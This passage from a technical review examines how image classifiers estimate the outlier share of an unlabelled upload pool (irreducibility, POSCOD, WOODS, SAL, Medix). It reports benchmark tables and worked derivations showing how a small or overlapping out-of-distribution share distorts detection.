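To obtain a single answer, Blanchard and colleagues added the assumption of *irreducibility*: the OOD distribution must not itself be a mixture that contains the ID distribution. It excludes the bot. Zhu, Fjeldsted and colleagues (2023), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility*, restate their result that the largest possible ID share is the lowest value of u over the ID inputs. In the notation used here,

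min u = (1 − π) + π·(min g),

so an estimator that finds this minimum returns π̂ = π·(1 − min g). (Strictly, "min" is an infimum that ignores sets of probability zero.) Under irreducibility, min g is zero and the estimate is right.

This assumption can hold even if the OOD uploads include plenty of ordinary cats, as long as they never include some other kind of ID picture. If they contain no horses, then g is zero on horses, and the horses alone are enough to determine π. The assumption fails when the OOD source covers everything that the ID source covers. For example, suppose ID inputs follow a bell curve along one feature, and OOD inputs follow a bell curve with the same centre and twice the standard deviation. The ratio g is then lowest at the centre, where it equals 0.5, so the estimate converges to half the true π. Zhu and colleagues describe a real case in gamma-ray detection, where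 background radiation usually covers a wider range of energies than the source of interest. A site that attracts uploads of every sort could have the same problem.

Finding the minimum is also a statistical problem, because the lowest of many noisy estimates usually has a large error. Garg and colleagues avoid this with Best Bin Estimation, which scores held-out ID and pool examples with the classifier and looks at those with the most ID-like scores. If this top bin holds 40% of the ID examples and 36% of the pool, the estimated ID share of the pool is 0.36/0.40 = 0.9. A smaller bin contains fewer OOD inputs but gives a noisier ratio, so the method uses the bin whose ratio has the lowest upper confidence bound. When some bin contains no OOD inputs, the error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size.

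A large network can also memorise the pool. It learns to classify particular ID pictures as "pool" because they appeared there in training, and its estimates of the ID share get worse as training goes on. To prevent this, Garg and colleagues' full method, (TED)ⁿ, alternates between estimation and training. It estimates the ID share, discards that fraction of the pool, starting with the most ID-like examples, and trains on the rest before estimating again.

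The test pools contained equal parts of two groups of classes. With a residual network on CIFAR-10, split into five classes against five, the average error in the estimate of the share π was 0.026 for (TED)ⁿ and 0.091 for Best Bin Estimation alone. The error of (TED)ⁿ was only 0.003 on handwritten ones against sevens, but 0.078 on cats against dogs. With a simpler fully connected network on the five-against-five task, it rose to 0.225, compared with 0.138 for DEDPUL. An error of 0.026 hardly matters when the true share is 0.5, since it changes the scale of g by about 5%. At π = 0.1, the same error could make the OOD term anywhere from 0.79 to 1.35 times its proper size.

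More recent work tries to relax irreducibility but requires other knowledge. Zhu and colleagues assume that the user can put an upper bound on the probability that a pool input belongs to the known class, and that this bound is exact for at least some inputs. An annotator who is an expert in one kind of picture might supply it. Their method keeps each pool input with a probability equal to its bound, runs an ordinary estimator of the known class's share on the inputs it kept, and multiplies the estimate by the fraction of the pool it kept. They ran the *DEDPUL* estimator with and without this step in ten tests that broke irreducibility. Without the step, the average estimate of the known class's share was too high in all ten tests. The step reduced the errors from a range of 0.035 to 0.060 to a range of 0.013 to 0.033.

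The earlier *Rethinking Class-Prior Estimation for Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2020) adds some of the pool to the known-class sample before estimating the known share. Zhu and colleagues prove that an idealised version of its practical algorithm understates that share when irreducibility holds. In eight of their ten tests, the method made the *DEDPUL* estimator less accurate.

*Mixture Proportion Estimation and Weakly-supervised Kernel Test for Conditional Independence* (2026) assumes instead that two parts of the input are independent once the component is known. The unknown share is then a root of a quadratic equation. Two parts of a photograph seem unlikely to meet this condition, but data that combine separate measurements might.

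Mielniczuk, Rejchel and Teisseyre (2025), in *Prior Shift Estimation for Positive Unlabeled Data*, estimate a share that changes over time by matching distributions in a new unlabelled sample. They also give an error bound that users can compute. This could help a site update its estimate of the OOD share as traffic changes, provided that the kinds of upload stay the same.

*Cost-Sensitive Unbiased Risk Estimation for Multi-Class Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2025) describes penalised objectives as a remedy for the systematic overestimation of the known share. A penalty can remove a particular estimator's bias, but it can't be used to distinguish the lorry explanation from the bot explanation, because both imply identical data.

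### Averaging over inputs that are surely ID

Narasimhan and colleagues build an estimate of π into their Algorithm 1, which trains one network to output class scores and an additional score s(x). It trains the class scores on the labelled pictures in the usual way, and trains s(x) to be high on labelled pictures and low on pool pictures. The loss averages over the labelled pictures and the pool separately, so a difference in their sizes doesn't distort the odds, and exp(−s(x)) estimates u(x).

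The algorithm then uses a "strictly inlier" set of inputs where the OOD density is zero. At these inputs, u equals 1 − π, so the average of exp(−s(x)) over the set estimates the ID share of the pool. Finally, the algorithm applies the correction and uses the resulting ĝ in the abstention rule, together with the class probabilities and the costs.

The recovered density ratio depends on how that set is chosen. Narasimhan and colleagues suggest picking prototypical examples, such as pictures that clearly show a cat or a dog, or taking a random subset of the ID data. Their experiments use a random 5% of the ID test set, which is 500 pictures for CIFAR-100.

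These two choices are not interchangeable. A calculation that does not appear in the paper gives the average of u over random ID inputs. Each input x occurs with density p_in(x), which cancels the denominator of u:

∫ p_in(x)·[p_wild(x)/p_in(x)] dx = (1 − π) + π·P_out(ID support).

The integral runs over the ID support, the set of inputs that can occur as ID data, and P_out(ID support) is the fraction of OOD inputs that fall inside it. The estimate of the OOD share is therefore π̂ = π·(1 − P_out(ID support)), which is right only when no OOD inputs fall inside the ID support. If they all do, the average is exactly 1 whatever π is, so π̂ is zero and the correction divides by zero.

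A moderate overlap is enough to cause problems. Suppose π = 0.2, 90% of animal pictures are unmistakable (g = 0), and the other 10% look like the soft toys that people also upload (g = 5). Then half of the OOD uploads fall inside the ID support.

| Inputs used | Value of u | Estimated π |
|---|---|---|
| Unmistakable animals only | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Random animal pictures | 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 1.8 = 0.9 | 0.1 |

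The random subset halves the estimate. The corrected ratio is then −1 instead of 0 for the unmistakable animals, and 9 instead of 5 for the toy-like ones. A carefully chosen set of prototypes would have given the correct estimate, as would an estimator based on the minimum of u, because irreducibility holds in this example.

The algorithm averages its estimate of u over the subset and subtracts that average from the estimate, so ĝ must average zero over the subset. Since a density ratio is never negative, this can be correct only if g is zero on practically every ID picture. That contradicts the reason for using a combined rule, which is to weigh g against r on ambiguous inputs.

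Sampling noise worsens the problem caused by heavy overlap. If the true average is close to 1, the measured average may exceed 1, which makes π̂ negative and reverses the OOD ranking. *Meta-learning for Positive-unlabeled Classification* (2024), which uses the same formula to estimate the known class's share from a density ratio, caps that share at 1. A cap prevents the reversal, but π̂ can still be zero.

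It is unclear how much this affected the published results. Several of the test pairs, such as CIFAR-100 objects and photographs of house numbers, probably overlap very little, so the random subset would do little harm there. Other pairs are less distinct. The benchmark that Franc and colleagues follow keeps only 6,526 of 10,000 Tiny ImageNet pictures as OOD data for CIFAR-100, because the rest share subjects with CIFAR-100. If a pool drew on all 10,000 and the excluded 35% were indistinguishable from ID pictures, Algorithm 1 would recover about 65% of the true OOD share and make the OOD term roughly one and a half times too large.

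Garg and colleagues' tests offer some indirect evidence. They included an older estimator by Elkan and Noto, which also requires that the two components share no inputs. On the five-against-five CIFAR-10 task with a residual network, that estimator's average error was 0.192, about seven times that of (TED)ⁿ.

If the strictly inlier pictures come from the training set, the network may have memorised them as ID, which lowers exp(−s(x)) and raises π̂. The experiments avoid this by using held-out test pictures. If a developer also uses the estimated pool share as a stand-in for the test OOD share ρ, as Narasimhan and colleagues suggest, any error in the estimate enters the abstention rule twice.

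### A sigmoid with a floor

Franc and colleagues estimate π while they train the second classifier. Their method, POSCOD, starts from a flaw in the standard sigmoid, the function that turns a classifier's score into a probability. Under this function, the odds that a picture came from the pool are the exponential of its score, so they approach zero as the score falls. But with samples of equal size, the true odds equal u, which never drops below 1 − π because the pool contains ID pictures of every kind.

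POSCOD's *corrected sigmoid* adds the missing floor:

probability that x came from the labelled set = 1/(1 + |a| + exp(θ·φ(x))),

where φ(x) is the vector of features the network computes for x, with a constant 1 attached, and training chooses both the weights θ and the number a. The odds of the pool are now |a| + exp(θ·φ(x)). Matching them to u = (1 − π) + πg shows what each part stands for: |a| is the ID share, and the exponential is πg. At π = 0.5 and with equal samples, the classifier can never be more than 67% sure that a picture came from the labelled set.

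When the samples differ in size, let π_U be the fraction of all training examples that come from the pool. The estimate of the pool OOD share is then

π̂ = 1 + |â| − |â|/π_U,

where â is the fitted value of a. With equal samples, this is just 1 − |â|. Nothing in the formula keeps it above zero. POSCOD divides the odds by π̂, adjusts for the sample sizes and leaves out the additive constant, which the threshold for its ID acceptance target absorbs.

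The exponential form comes from a theorem about normal distributions. If the features of ID and OOD inputs are both normally distributed, with different means and the same covariance matrix, the logarithm of g is linear in the features and the corrected sigmoid is exact. Irreducibility also holds here, since g falls towards zero in the direction away from the OOD mean. Franc and colleagues point out that the model may fit well even when the features are not normal, and recommend checking it on each dataset. It would fit badly in the earlier example of the wider bell curve, because g rises on both sides of the centre, which no linear score can do.

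The table shows their comparison of the two sigmoids on ImageNet with a pool that is half OOD, using the same area score as before (in percent, lower is better). The sum is the full SCOD rule, and the ratio alone is a pure OOD detector scored on the same combined task.

| OOD set | Sum, corrected | Sum, standard | Ratio alone, corrected | Ratio alone, standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-Hard | 6.37 | 7.28 | 14.25 | 13.88 |
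| NINCO | 7.44 | 8.83 | 16.67 | 15.21 |
| iNaturalist | 4.16 | 5.15 | 12.70 | 11.32 |
| Textures | 4.38 | 5.33 | 13.19 | 11.54 |
| OpenImage-O | 6.48 | 7.22 | 15.65 | 13.57 |

The corrected sigmoid improved the sum on all five sets, by 0.7 to 1.4 points, but made the ratio alone worse on all five, by 0.4 to 2.1 points. This roughly matches the algebra. The correction fixes the scale of the OOD term, which matters in a sum, but there is no reason to expect it to improve the order, which is all that the ratio alone uses.

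The gains are modest, however, and may partly have other causes. The sum based on the mixed pool beat the earlier sum based on clean OOD examples on four of the five sets, by up to 0.9 points. Mixing ID pictures into an OOD sample adds no information about g, so differences of this size probably reflect how each model was fitted and scaled.

The comparison also puts the standard sigmoid at a disadvantage. On ImageNet, Franc and colleagues trained only the last layer of the network, and a linear score on fixed features can't level off at a floor. A network that can change its features can produce a floor, so a standard sigmoid may still learn u. Algorithm 1 uses the standard sigmoid this way and then estimates π in a separate step, although Franc and colleagues describe earlier work as using a standard sigmoid without estimating π. The table does not show which of the two methods is better.

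POSCOD's results on CIFAR-10 show the effect of a wrong scale. With CIFAR-100 as the OOD data, its sum scored 8.93%, worse than the 6.70% for top-class probability alone. When Franc and colleagues searched for the best weight on the test data, the same two scores reached 5.07%, so the estimate of g contained useful information but the formula gave it the wrong weight. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are hard to tell apart because both consist of small photographs of everyday objects and animals. When the OOD data were house numbers, which look nothing like CIFAR-10, POSCOD scored 0.37% and top-class probability scored 4.57%.

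Like the minimum-based estimators, POSCOD needs irreducibility to identify π. Franc and colleagues consider this assumption practical and typically satisfied in the real world. That seems reasonable for a classifier with many classes, because the assumption fails only if the OOD source covers all of them. The CIFAR-10 result suggests that the more immediate risk is a model that fits u poorly where in-distribution and OOD inputs are similar.

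### Counting by hand

The owners of a real log can also estimate π by having people mark the OOD pictures in a random sample from the pool. With n labels, the standard error of this estimate is √(π(1 − π)/n), which is 1.5 percentage points for n = 400 and π = 0.1.

Two standard errors either way give a range of 7% to 13%, which puts the OOD term between 0.77 and 1.43 times its correct size. That is easily accurate enough to keep A and B in the right order. The method needs more labels when OOD inputs are rare. At π = 0.01, 400 labeled pictures include about four OOD ones, and the standard error is half the OOD share. Matching the relative precision of the first case would take about 4,400 labels.

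Hand-labelling doesn't depend on the network's features or on irreducibility. A person can usually tell a soft toy from a cat even if the network can't. If some OOD pictures are identical to ID ones, as with the bot's animal pictures, people will label them ID too, and only a record of where each upload came from would distinguish them.

The sample has to be random. Pictures that the classifier has already rejected contain far too many OOD inputs, so they can't be used as the sample even though reviewers look at them anyway. In the earlier example of a rule that accepts 90% of animal pictures and 20% of other uploads, 47% of the rejected pictures are OOD when π is 0.1. Pictures that an algorithm selects for labeling because they are informative aren't a random sample either. *Out-of-Distribution Learning with Human Feedback* (2024), for example, allows a fixed number of human labels on a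 wild pool to train a better classifier and OOD detector. Labels chosen for that purpose would need reweighting before they could be used to estimate π.

The labellers also need a definition of OOD. The same paper splits the OOD part of its pool into inputs with unfamiliar content and inputs that show a known class in an unfamiliar form, such as a pencil sketch of a cat. A labeller asked whether the picture shows a known animal will count the sketch as ID, but a classifier trained to tell photographs from the pool will treat it as OOD. The π̂ estimated from these labels would then be too low for the u it is meant to correct.

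A labelled sample helps even a developer who prefers an automatic estimate. If Algorithm 1 returns 0.05 and the hand count gives 0.10 with a standard error of 0.015, overlap between ID and OOD inputs is a likely cause of the difference. With π = 0.1, the 400 labelled pictures also include about 40 OOD ones, which may be enough for a rough direct search for the weight on u, without estimating π.

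## How a small OOD share makes learning harder

With unlimited data, a learner can rank inputs correctly as long as the pool's OOD share π is above zero. When the pool is finite, a small π means that the learner has fewer OOD inputs to learn from and has to find them among more ID inputs. Both effects are easiest to see when the pool's OOD inputs come from the same source as the test OOD inputs, as in nearly all of the experiments below.

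### Rejecting as much of the pool as the cap allows

WOODS, the method of Katz-Samuels and colleagues, trains one network to be both the classifier and the OOD detector. It starts from a network already trained on the labelled classes, then trains the detector to accept as few pool inputs as possible while rejecting at most a fraction α of the labelled ID inputs and keeping the classification loss below a limit τ. In the experiments, α is 5% and τ is twice the loss of the starting network.

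WOODS limits the classification loss over all ID inputs, including any that the detector rejects. This limit helps preserve the classifier's accuracy while the network learns to detect OOD inputs, but it doesn't train the detector to reject a blurred image of a cat. WOODS is therefore an OOD detector and not a full SCOD method.

Its OOD score is the network's *energy*,

E(x) = −log Σ exp(f_k(x)),

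where f_k(x) is the network's raw score for class k. Energy is low when at least one class score is high. Training pushes the energy of labelled inputs below zero and the energy of pool inputs above it. A plain count of accepted inputs gives gradient descent nothing to follow, so WOODS replaces the count with a smooth sigmoid loss. It enforces the two limits with penalties, and raises a penalty whenever an epoch ends with that limit exceeded by more than a set tolerance.

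The objective looks wrong at first, because it treats accepting any of the pool's ID inputs as a mistake. The cap on ID rejections is what makes it work. Let a be the ID acceptance rate and b the OOD acceptance rate, so that the detector accepts a fraction

(1 − π)·a + π·b

of the pool. The cap requires a to be at least 0.95. Minimising the sum pushes a down to 0.95 and no further, which fixes the first term, and after that the only way to lower the sum is to lower b. The rule that accepts the fewest pool inputs is then also the rule that accepts the fewest OOD inputs, for any π above zero.

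Blanchard and colleagues had proved this for plain counts, and Katz-Samuels and colleagues extended the proof to the sigmoid loss. The sigmoid suits the argument because its losses for the labels "ID" and "OOD" always add up to one, as counts do. The usual logistic loss lacks this property. The proof also assumes that some rule rejects exactly 5% of ID inputs and accepts as few OOD inputs as any rule that rejects at most 5% of ID inputs. This is a mild assumption with a continuous score, since a detector that rejects only 3% of ID inputs can reach 5% with a tighter threshold, which can't make it accept more OOD inputs.

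### Why a cap on all rejections breaks the trick

Suppose the user instead requires the rule to accept at least a fraction κ of all test inputs, of which a fraction ρ are OOD. A short calculation, which is not in the paper, shows what happens to the WOODS objective. The minimiser uses up the whole rejection budget, so (1 − ρ)·a + ρ·b = κ. Solving for a and substituting it into the pool acceptance rate gives

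(1 − π)·κ/(1 − ρ) + b·(π − ρ)/(1 − ρ).

Lowering b improves the objective only if π is greater than ρ. When the pool has the same mixture as the test stream, π equals ρ and b drops out of the objective. For example, with a pool of 1,000 uploads that includes 100 OOD pictures, and a budget of 100 rejections, one rule could reject the 100 OOD pictures and another could reject 100 animals. Both rules accept 900 uploads, so the objective has the same value for both.

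The coefficient of b is negative if ρ is greater than π, which may happen if OOD uploads have become more common since the owners saved the pool. The objective then favours accepting OOD inputs and rejecting animals. A developer working under a total cap therefore cannot use this shortcut, but can still estimate the density ratio and search for λ as before.

### Where the factor 1/π comes from

Katz-Samuels and colleagues bound the error of the learned detector when it has n labelled inputs and m pool inputs. With high probability,

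OOD loss ≤ best achievable OOD loss + (c/π)·(ε_n + ε_m),

where c is a constant, and ε_n and ε_m are sampling errors that shrink as the two samples grow and are larger for more flexible networks. The ID rejection loss and the classification loss exceed their limits by at most a multiple of ε_n, with no factor of 1/π.

The factor arises because the pool acceptance rate weights b by only π. At π = 0.05, lowering the OOD acceptance rate by ten percentage points lowers the pool acceptance rate by only half a point, which the learner has to distinguish from sampling noise.

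A small π magnifies errors from the labelled sample in the same way. Suppose a detector rejects 5.5% of ID inputs, but only 5% of those in the labelled sample. At π = 0.05, the extra rejections lower pool acceptance by 0.475 points, as much as a 9.5-point increase in OOD rejection would, so a detector that slightly exceeds the cap can appear to be much better at detecting OOD inputs.

If both sampling errors shrink like one over the square root of the sample size, holding the bound steady as π falls from 0.5 to 0.05 takes 100 times as much data of both kinds. A rough comparison, again not from the paper, separates the two causes. If someone picked the OOD inputs out of the pool by hand, the learner would have πm clean examples and a sampling error proportional to 1/√(πm). The bound for the mixed pool is proportional to 1/(π√m), which is larger by a factor of 1/√π, or about 4.5 at π = 0.05.

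This is an upper bound, so it does not show that real errors grow this fast. The formal version covers only two classes. The bound is also weak for large networks, since a network that can memorise random labels has sampling errors that barely shrink with more data. Katz-Samuels and colleagues conjecture that training on both tasks at once, weight decay and a low learning rate all help limit memorisation.

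### What the error does in practice

The same paper includes the most useful direct test, which compares five values of π. The ID data are CIFAR-100 or CIFAR-10. Half of the 50,000 training images are used as labelled data, and the other half are the pool's ID inputs. The pool's OOD inputs come from 300K Random Images, a collection of miscellaneous small images. The results here are for held-out images from that collection.

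Two older methods, Outlier Exposure and energy-regularised training, treated every input in the same pools as an outlier. Energy-regularised training raises the energy of those inputs. The table gives FPR95, the percentage of OOD inputs accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs.

| ID data and method | π = 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, Outlier Exposure | 75.33 | 72.18 | 65.40 | 53.70 | 44.29 |
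| CIFAR-100, energy-regularised | 66.91 | 64.24 | 56.07 | 48.12 | 43.42 |
| CIFAR-100, WOODS | 62.48 | 55.51 | 49.87 | 45.00 | 45.61 |
| CIFAR-10, Outlier Exposure | 33.69 | 30.69 | 24.94 | 16.32 | 10.43 |
| CIFAR-10, energy-regularised | 29.34 | 24.59 | 19.54 | 13.86 | 9.82 |
| CIFAR-10, WOODS | 24.39 | 19.82 | 15.98 | 11.82 | 10.01 |

All three methods get worse as π falls, but WOODS gets worse the least. At π = 0.05, 95% of the pool inputs are in-distribution, and the older methods train on them as if they were OOD. This also lowers Outlier Exposure's classification accuracy, which is 73.63% on CIFAR-100, compared with 75.92% for WOODS.

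When the pool is entirely OOD (π = 1), treating every pool input as an outlier is correct, and the ranking reverses on CIFAR-100, where WOODS comes last. This reversal is weak evidence because WOODS trails energy-regularised training by 2.2 points, less than its standard error of 3.0 over five runs. On CIFAR-10 the two are only 0.2 points apart. It seems safer to conclude that WOODS has no advantage left at π = 1 than that it is worse.

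For WOODS on CIFAR-100, raising π from 0.05 to 0.2 cuts error by 12.6 points, while raising it from 0.2 to 1.0 cuts only another 4.3. Two curves, 45 + 0.87/π and 39 + 5.3/√π, each stay within two points of all five values. The first would support the bound, while the second has the shape to expect if scarcity alone were the problem. Five noisy values can't settle which is right, and the curves differ widely outside the tested range. At π = 0.01, the first gives an impossible error of 132% and the second gives 92%.

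The sweep also makes learning from small shares easier than a real log would, for two reasons. The first is that Katz-Samuels and colleagues draw the pool's OOD pictures from a reserve of more than 200,000. Each training step uses a batch of 128 pool inputs, each OOD with probability π, so at π = 0.05 a batch contains six or seven OOD pictures on average. A log of 10,000 uploads with the same π contains only 500 OOD pictures, and the network trains on the same 500 in every epoch, which gives it more chance to memorise them.

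The other reason is that Katz-Samuels and colleagues chose the training settings using clean OOD pictures, which the owner of a log doesn't have. They also propose a method that doesn't need those pictures, which is to choose the setting that accepts the fewest held-out pool inputs while rejecting at most 5% of held-out ID inputs. The algebra behind the WOODS objective justifies this method too, but the guarantee has the same factor of 1/π. If two detectors accept ID inputs at the same rate but their OOD acceptance rates differ by ten points, their acceptance rates on a pool with π = 0.05 differ by only half a point. With 1,000 held-out pool inputs, the standard error of each measured rate is about 0.8 points.

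### Easy outliers survive dilution

The source of the OOD inputs matters more than π over most of this range. With CIFAR-100 as ID data, matched sources and π at 0.1, WOODS accepts 0.52% of pictures of house numbers, 17.92% of textures, 37.90% of places and 55.51% of the random images.

The pool-to-labelled density ratio from the previous section, u = (1 − π) + πg, explains why easy sources are less sensitive to π. For example, a lorry might have g = 50 and a soft toy g = 3.

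| π | u for the lorry (g = 50) | u for the soft toy (g = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3.45 | 1.10 |
| 0.1 | 5.90 | 1.20 |
| 0.5 | 25.50 | 2.00 |

Even at π = 0.05, pictures like the lorry are more than three times as common in the pool as in the labelled set, and a modest sample can reveal this difference. Pictures like the toy are only 10% more common in the pool, so detecting the difference reliably takes far more data. A small π should therefore harm learning most where OOD inputs resemble ID ones.

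### Filtering the pool first

Since dilution is part of the problem, a developer could try to pick out the likely outliers before training the detector. Du, Fang and colleagues (2024) do this with a method called SAL ("Separate And Learn") in *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?*

SAL first trains a classifier on the labelled pictures and averages their gradients. A picture's gradient describes how training on it would change the network's weights. For each pool picture, SAL computes the gradient in the last layer, using the classifier's own prediction as the label, and subtracts the average. The remainder tends to be small for an ordinary animal picture, because the network already fits pictures like it, and large for a lorry.

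SAL then finds the direction along which the pool's remainders are largest overall (the top singular vector of their matrix) and scores each picture by the squared length of its remainder in that direction. It sets a threshold that 95% of the labelled pictures score below and treats any pool picture above it as a candidate outlier. Finally, it trains the ordinary classifier together with a detector that separates the labelled pictures from the candidates.

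The filter's *ID filtering error* is the fraction of the pool's ID inputs that it flags as OOD, and its *OOD filtering error* is the fraction of OOD inputs that it fails to flag. Du and colleagues bound both errors.

The bound on the ID error contains a term proportional to 1/√((1 − π)m), which rises with π because the pool has fewer ID inputs. The bound on the OOD error contains a term proportional to 1/(π√n) and, when the network has many weights, another proportional to 1/(π√((1 − π)m)). Both fall at first as π grows, but the second rises again as π approaches 1. A further term can grow with π, but it is zero as long as the pool's gradients differ enough from the ID gradients. Du and colleagues checked this condition and found it easy to meet.

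They tested these predictions with CIFAR-100 as the ID data and texture images as the OOD source for both the pool and the test set. The fourth column below is calculated from their two error rates and does not appear in the paper.

| π | ID filtering error | OOD filtering error | OOD share of the candidates | FPR95 of the final detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3.1% | 37% | 52% | 5.77% |
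| 0.1 | 3.7% | 30% | 68% | 5.73% |
| 0.2 | 4.5% | 22% | 81% | 5.71% |
| 0.5 | 4.7% | 20% | 94% | 5.64% |
| 0.7 | 4.7% | 23% | 97% | 5.79% |
| 0.9 | 4.8% | 26% | 99% | 5.88% |
| 1.0 | 4.8% | 29% | 100% | 5.92% |

Both errors move in the predicted directions, but the match is loose. If the further term is zero, the OOD bound is smallest at a π of two thirds or more and goes to infinity at π = 1, whereas the measured OOD error is lowest at π = 0.5 and only 29% at π = 1.0. The ID error levels off just under 5%, probably because the threshold lets 5% of labelled pictures through by design. The ID error also has a value at π = 1.0, where the pool contains no ID inputs to flag, so Du and colleagues presumably measured it on other ID pictures.

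The final detector's FPR95 hardly changes, staying between 5.64% and 5.92%, a range smaller than the ±0.34 that Du and colleagues report for this source at π = 0.1. The fourth column suggests why. The filter turns a pool that is 5% OOD into a candidate set that is about half OOD, and the detector trains on that set. The filter still misses more than a third of the outliers at a 5% OOD share, but the detector doesn't need all of them if the rest look similar.

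Textures are a fairly easy source, so this sweep doesn't show that filtering makes π irrelevant in general. The main comparison gives some evidence on a harder source, pictures of places, but only at π = 0.1. SAL accepts 3.53% of these OOD inputs, while a variant of WOODS that replaces the energy score with a small separate network accepts 29.58%. Averaged over five sources, SAL accepts 1.88% and the WOODS variant accepts 7.80%.

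SAL's guarantee has a weakness that the WOODS bound lacks. The bound on the final detector's loss includes a term proportional to

((1 − π)/π)·R*,

where R* is the lowest average loss that the classifier could reach on ID data. Collecting more data does not shrink this term. The fraction in front is the number of ID inputs in the pool for each OOD input, which is 1 at π = 0.5 and 19 at π = 0.05. Du and colleagues argue that R* is close to zero for very large networks, so the term hardly matters.

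That is plausible when every picture has one clear label, but less so for the ambiguous inputs that selective classification is meant to handle. If a blurred picture could equally well be a cat or a dog, no classifier can bring its expected loss to zero. Such a picture also has a large gradient whichever label the network predicts, so the filter may flag it as an outlier. A SCOD user would want to reject the picture anyway, but if the candidates include many pictures like it, the detector's output mixes conditional risk with the density ratio, and a rule that adds the two scores would count the same risk twice.

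### A filter based on medians

*Medix* (Abbas, Falahati and colleagues, 2025) keeps SAL's second stage but replaces the filter. It computes the same kind of gradient for each pool input and takes the median of each coordinate over the whole pool. It then measures the distance between this vector of medians and the average gradient of the labelled data. It calculates how much removing each pool input would shrink this distance, and discards the k inputs with the largest effect. It repeats this until no removal makes much difference, and the discarded inputs become the candidate outliers.

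In a preliminary experiment, Abbas and colleagues added house-number pictures step by step to 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures. The distance, which the filter uses as its signal, grew steadily. This signal is likely to be weak when π is small, because a few outliers move a median only slightly. Suppose that in some coordinate every OOD gradient lies above every ID gradient. The pool's median is then at the 53rd percentile of the ID values if π is 0.05, and at the 56th if π is 0.1. At π = 0.5, the median can reach the largest ID value.

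Medix sets π to 0.5 by default, while WOODS and SAL use 0.1. At π = 0.5, Medix's average FPR95 is 5.42% on CIFAR-100 and 0.80% on CIFAR-10, compared with 6.74% and 3.40% for WOODS trained on the same kind of pool. WOODS did better with ImageNet as ID data and textures as OOD data, at 5.43% compared with 7.53% for Medix. The main comparisons leave out SAL, so they don't show whether medians are a better filter than projections. Abbas and colleagues also don't list a sweep over π among their additional experiments.

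Their theory gives little information about small OOD shares. It concerns an ideal filter that keeps exactly as many pool inputs as there are ID inputs in the pool. Every OOD input it keeps replaces one ID input, so its ID filtering error can't exceed π/(1 − π). For π up to 0.5, the bound on the OOD filtering error includes the term (1 − π)/(2π). An error rate can't exceed 1, so a bound of 1 or more is uninformative. The ID bound reaches 1 at π = 0.5, the default, and the OOD bound is above 1 whenever π is below one third. The two bounds can be informative together only when π is between one third and 0.5, and more data would not widen that range.

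The practical algorithm might still work at lower shares, but it would need different settings. Abbas and colleagues choose k from values between 4,000 and 20,000. A pool with 25,000 ID pictures and π = 0.1 contains about 2,800 OOD pictures, so even the smallest k would discard at least 1,200 ID pictures in the first round. A developer who doesn't know π would have trouble choosing a better value.

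Abbas and colleagues fairly criticize the earlier experiments for fixing the mixture of ID and OOD inputs in each training batch. Real logs mix these inputs across the whole dataset, and Medix filters the dataset as a whole.

### The combined rule on ImageNet

The sweeps so far measure only OOD detection. Franc and colleagues ran a sweep for the full SCOD task with POSCOD, their corrected-sigmoid method. They varied the OOD share of the pool but kept the test data half OOD, so any change in the score comes from training.

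The table shows the area score used earlier for SCOD, in percent, where lower is better. The last two columns give the best combination of top-class probability with an existing OOD score, which needs no pool. For the column marked "tuned", Franc and colleagues chose the combination's settings using the test data.

| OOD set | π = 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | No pool, tuned | No pool, untuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
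| SSB-Hard | 17.20 | 13.91 | 10.94 | 9.67 | 6.37 | 16.01 | 17.00 |
| NINCO | 12.41 | 12.68 | 10.11 | 10.27 | 7.44 | 11.75 | 12.96 |
| iNaturalist | 4.54 | 4.36 | 4.30 | 4.27 | 4.16 | 5.53 | 6.76 |
| Textures | 5.52 | 4.98 | 4.83 | 4.60 | 4.38 | 5.91 | 6.95 |
| OpenImage-O | 9.11 | 7.68 | 7.67 | 7.17 | 6.48 | 7.41 | 8.66 |

The values for π = 0.5 come from the paper's main comparison. The sweep lists lower ones, such as 5.88 instead of 6.37 for SSB-Hard. These match the scores that Franc and colleagues obtained elsewhere by tuning the weight on the test data, so they make the change from π = 0.4 to π = 0.5 look too large. The distortion is much larger for SIRC, the multiplicative rule. Its SSB-Hard score in the sweep falls from 16.80 at π = 0.4 to 8.63 at π = 0.5, but its untuned score at π = 0.5 is 14.27.

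The two extremes fit the account of easy and hard outliers. On the plant photographs of iNaturalist, a pool that is one tenth OOD (π = 0.1) lowers the score from 9.27% for top-class probability alone to 4.54%, and a larger share brings little further improvement. On SSB-Hard, whose categories are closer to those in ImageNet, the same share gives 17.20%, hardly better than the 17.43% for top-class probability alone, but the score improves by more than ten points as π rises to 0.5.

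At π = 0.1, POSCOD beats the tuned combinations on two of the five sets and the untuned ones on three. It beats both on all five only when π is at least 0.4. The tuned combinations are a demanding standard because they were tuned on test data, which no user could do. Even the untuned results slightly overstate how well the alternatives would do, since they use the best OOD score for each set. Still, the advantage in the paper's headline results depends partly on a pool that is half OOD. For a developer whose log is one tenth OOD, the results at π = 0.1 are more relevant.

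The sweep doesn't show which part of the method fails at small shares. The estimated density ratio may rank inputs in the wrong order, or it may only have the wrong scale. The sweep doesn't include scores with the weight tuned at each π, which would help separate these explanations. Franc and colleagues expect the method to fail as π approaches zero.

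## When the pool's outliers differ from those met later

A pool carries information only about its own outliers. Write p_pool for the density of the OOD inputs in the pool, and p_test for the density of the OOD inputs that the deployed classifier meets. With unlimited data and the correct π, the methods described so far recover

g_pool(x) = p_pool(x)/p_in(x),

but the best abstention rule needs p_test(x)/p_in(x). If the sources match, the two ratios are equal. If they don't, a better estimate of π can't help, because the ratio has the wrong density on top.

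### A correct ratio for the wrong outliers

The earlier lorry-site example, where every OOD upload is a lorry outdoors, shows how badly the rule can fail when later outliers differ from the pool's. With π = 0.2, outdoor scenes make up 60% of the pool and 50% of the labelled pictures, so u is 1.2 outdoors and 0.8 indoors. The correction turns these into density ratios of 2 and 0, which are correct for lorries. The rule then rejects outdoor scenes and accepts no OOD uploads.

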